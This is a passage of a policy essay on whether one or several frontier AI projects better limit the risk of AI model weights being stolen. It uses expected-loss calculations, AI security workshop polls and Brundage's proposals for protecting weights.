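Brundage's proposals involve the same choice. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for well-tested, openly published designs that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. These could improve security at many companies, especially those with little money. But an attacker who found a flaw in a widely used design could try to exploit it at every company that used it. A shared design would still be worthwhile if it removed more weaknesses from individual companies than it introduced across all of them.

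A breach that is detected can also make the next one less likely. If the victim discovers how the thieves got in and warns the other companies, those companies can fix the same weakness.

### Rare and very large losses

The expected cost does not show how large the worst loss could be. In the original example, the lone project has a 90 percent chance of losing nothing in a year and a 10 percent chance of losing 150. With five projects and independent breaches, the chance of some loss rises to 41 percent, but the total loss is usually 65, and it reaches only 125 even if thieves breach all five.

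A government might reasonably give the loss of 150 more weight than it gets in the average, because a country can recover from many moderate losses but may not recover from a very large one. Suppose a loss twice as large is four times as bad. Squaring each possible loss before averaging then gives 2,250 for the lone project and about 1,930 for the five, so the lone project is worse by this measure even though its average loss is lower.

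The same concern can also be a reason against having several projects. If the worst outcome is a biological attack that kills millions, a leak from any of the five could lead to it. If the misuse loss is 1,000 instead of 50, the expected cost is 110 for the single project and 417 for the five.

Scher argues more generally that people should take fewer gambles when losses would be very bad, and that more projects mean more gambles. He was writing mainly about projects that might build an AI nobody can control. A Forethought author replied that a single responsible laboratory might save the rest by solving a safety problem and sharing the solution.

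The reply is less convincing for theft. A responsible company could help defenders prepare for a leak from a competitor, or share its security methods before one happens, but it could not get the stolen file back.

Whether a cautious government should prefer one project or several therefore depends on which danger it considers greater. More projects reduce the risk that a close rival will overtake a lone leader, but each extra holder of closed weights increases the risk that somebody will misuse a model in a way that cannot be undone.

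### How likely theft is

Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*, because so many breaches stay secret. The available evidence consists mostly of expert opinion.

Dean drew on two anonymous polls taken at AI security workshops. Of the 27 participants polled at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

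The 78 percent is the share of people who agreed, not the probability of a theft. If "most likely" means a chance of at least 50 percent over about five years, those who agreed put the yearly chance at 13 percent or more for all American companies together. If four companies face equal and independent risks, that is at least 3.4 percent a year for each.

The 10 percent in the example is higher than this minimum, but those who agreed may have thought a theft was nearly certain. Using 3.4 percent instead would reduce both totals, and the total for the five projects would still be about twice that for the single project.

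Seventeen of the same 27 participants agreed that no AI company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Fifteen disagreed that the government could secure an entire frontier project to that level in less than six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion and AI security as its top defence priority. These answers give reason to doubt that officials could quickly protect several projects after a theft.

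The other poll, in January 2025, had only about ten participants and asked for probabilities. On average, they gave a 42 percent chance that Stargate, a very large American computing project, or one of similar size would reach SL5 before 2028. They gave a 47 percent chance that if a state stole American weights in 2027, the US government would discover the theft within a month. If they were right, warnings to other companies would often come late.

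They also considered a US government project with 200 top AI researchers, chosen carefully to keep spies out. They estimated a 51 percent chance that it would still include at least one foreign spy or someone acting under coercion, and a 32 percent chance for a similar Chinese project.

The American estimate partly supports Forethought's point about size. If each researcher independently has the same risk of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 66 percent with 300 researchers and 97 percent with 1,000. That chance is the same whether the 1,000 work for one project or are split among five. But a spy in one of five companies can reach only that company's secrets, and many employees may have no way to copy the weights.

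The polls covered small groups of people already interested in AI security, who may worry about theft more than other specialists do. The polls are also almost two years old. The lack of a confirmed theft since then is only weak evidence against their estimates, because even if the chance of a theft were 13 percent a year, the chance of two years without one would be about three in four.

Dean's definition of a security level offers another way to think about *p*. A project reaches a given level for its weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing them in under two months. That leaves each attempt a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a year is about 10 percent with two independent attempts and about 26 percent with six. A project that attracts three times as many attempts can therefore be more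 likely to lose its weights than another at the same level.

The large poll asked only about states, while misuse loss depends partly on criminals, who are less capable. Suppose states have a 10 percent yearly chance of breaching each project and cause only lead loss, while criminals have a 1 percent chance and cause only misuse loss. With the original losses, the expected loss is 10.5 for the lone project and about 10 for the five. The large difference in the first example disappears, unless states that steal weights then leak or sell them.

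Brundage is more hopeful about keeping states out. He half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts many of their reasons. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about $1 billion. Companies that are only a few months ahead of their closest competitors can't adopt security measures that halve the speed of their research without risking their lead.

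Brundage proposes concentrating on protecting the weights of the most important models. The weights form a very large file, and hardly anyone needs direct access to it, even among a company's researchers. Engineers can let people use the model while strictly limiting what data leaves the data centre. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that protect internet commerce. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and billions of people rely on them, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

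He thinks it would cost too much to protect most algorithmic secrets, so his optimism covers only part of what a rival might steal. His optimism is also only about what is possible. He expects that companies' present efforts won't stop the most capable states, and he wants governments to help pay for better technology. This is compatible with the Berkeley poll, where most participants thought companies would need the government's help.

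Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equal one. That would be easier when many developers hold comparable models, because a thief that is only slightly behind can build its own fairly soon. For a rival years behind a lone leader, even a very expensive theft could be cheaper than catching up. The lone project would then need stronger security to deter theft equally well.
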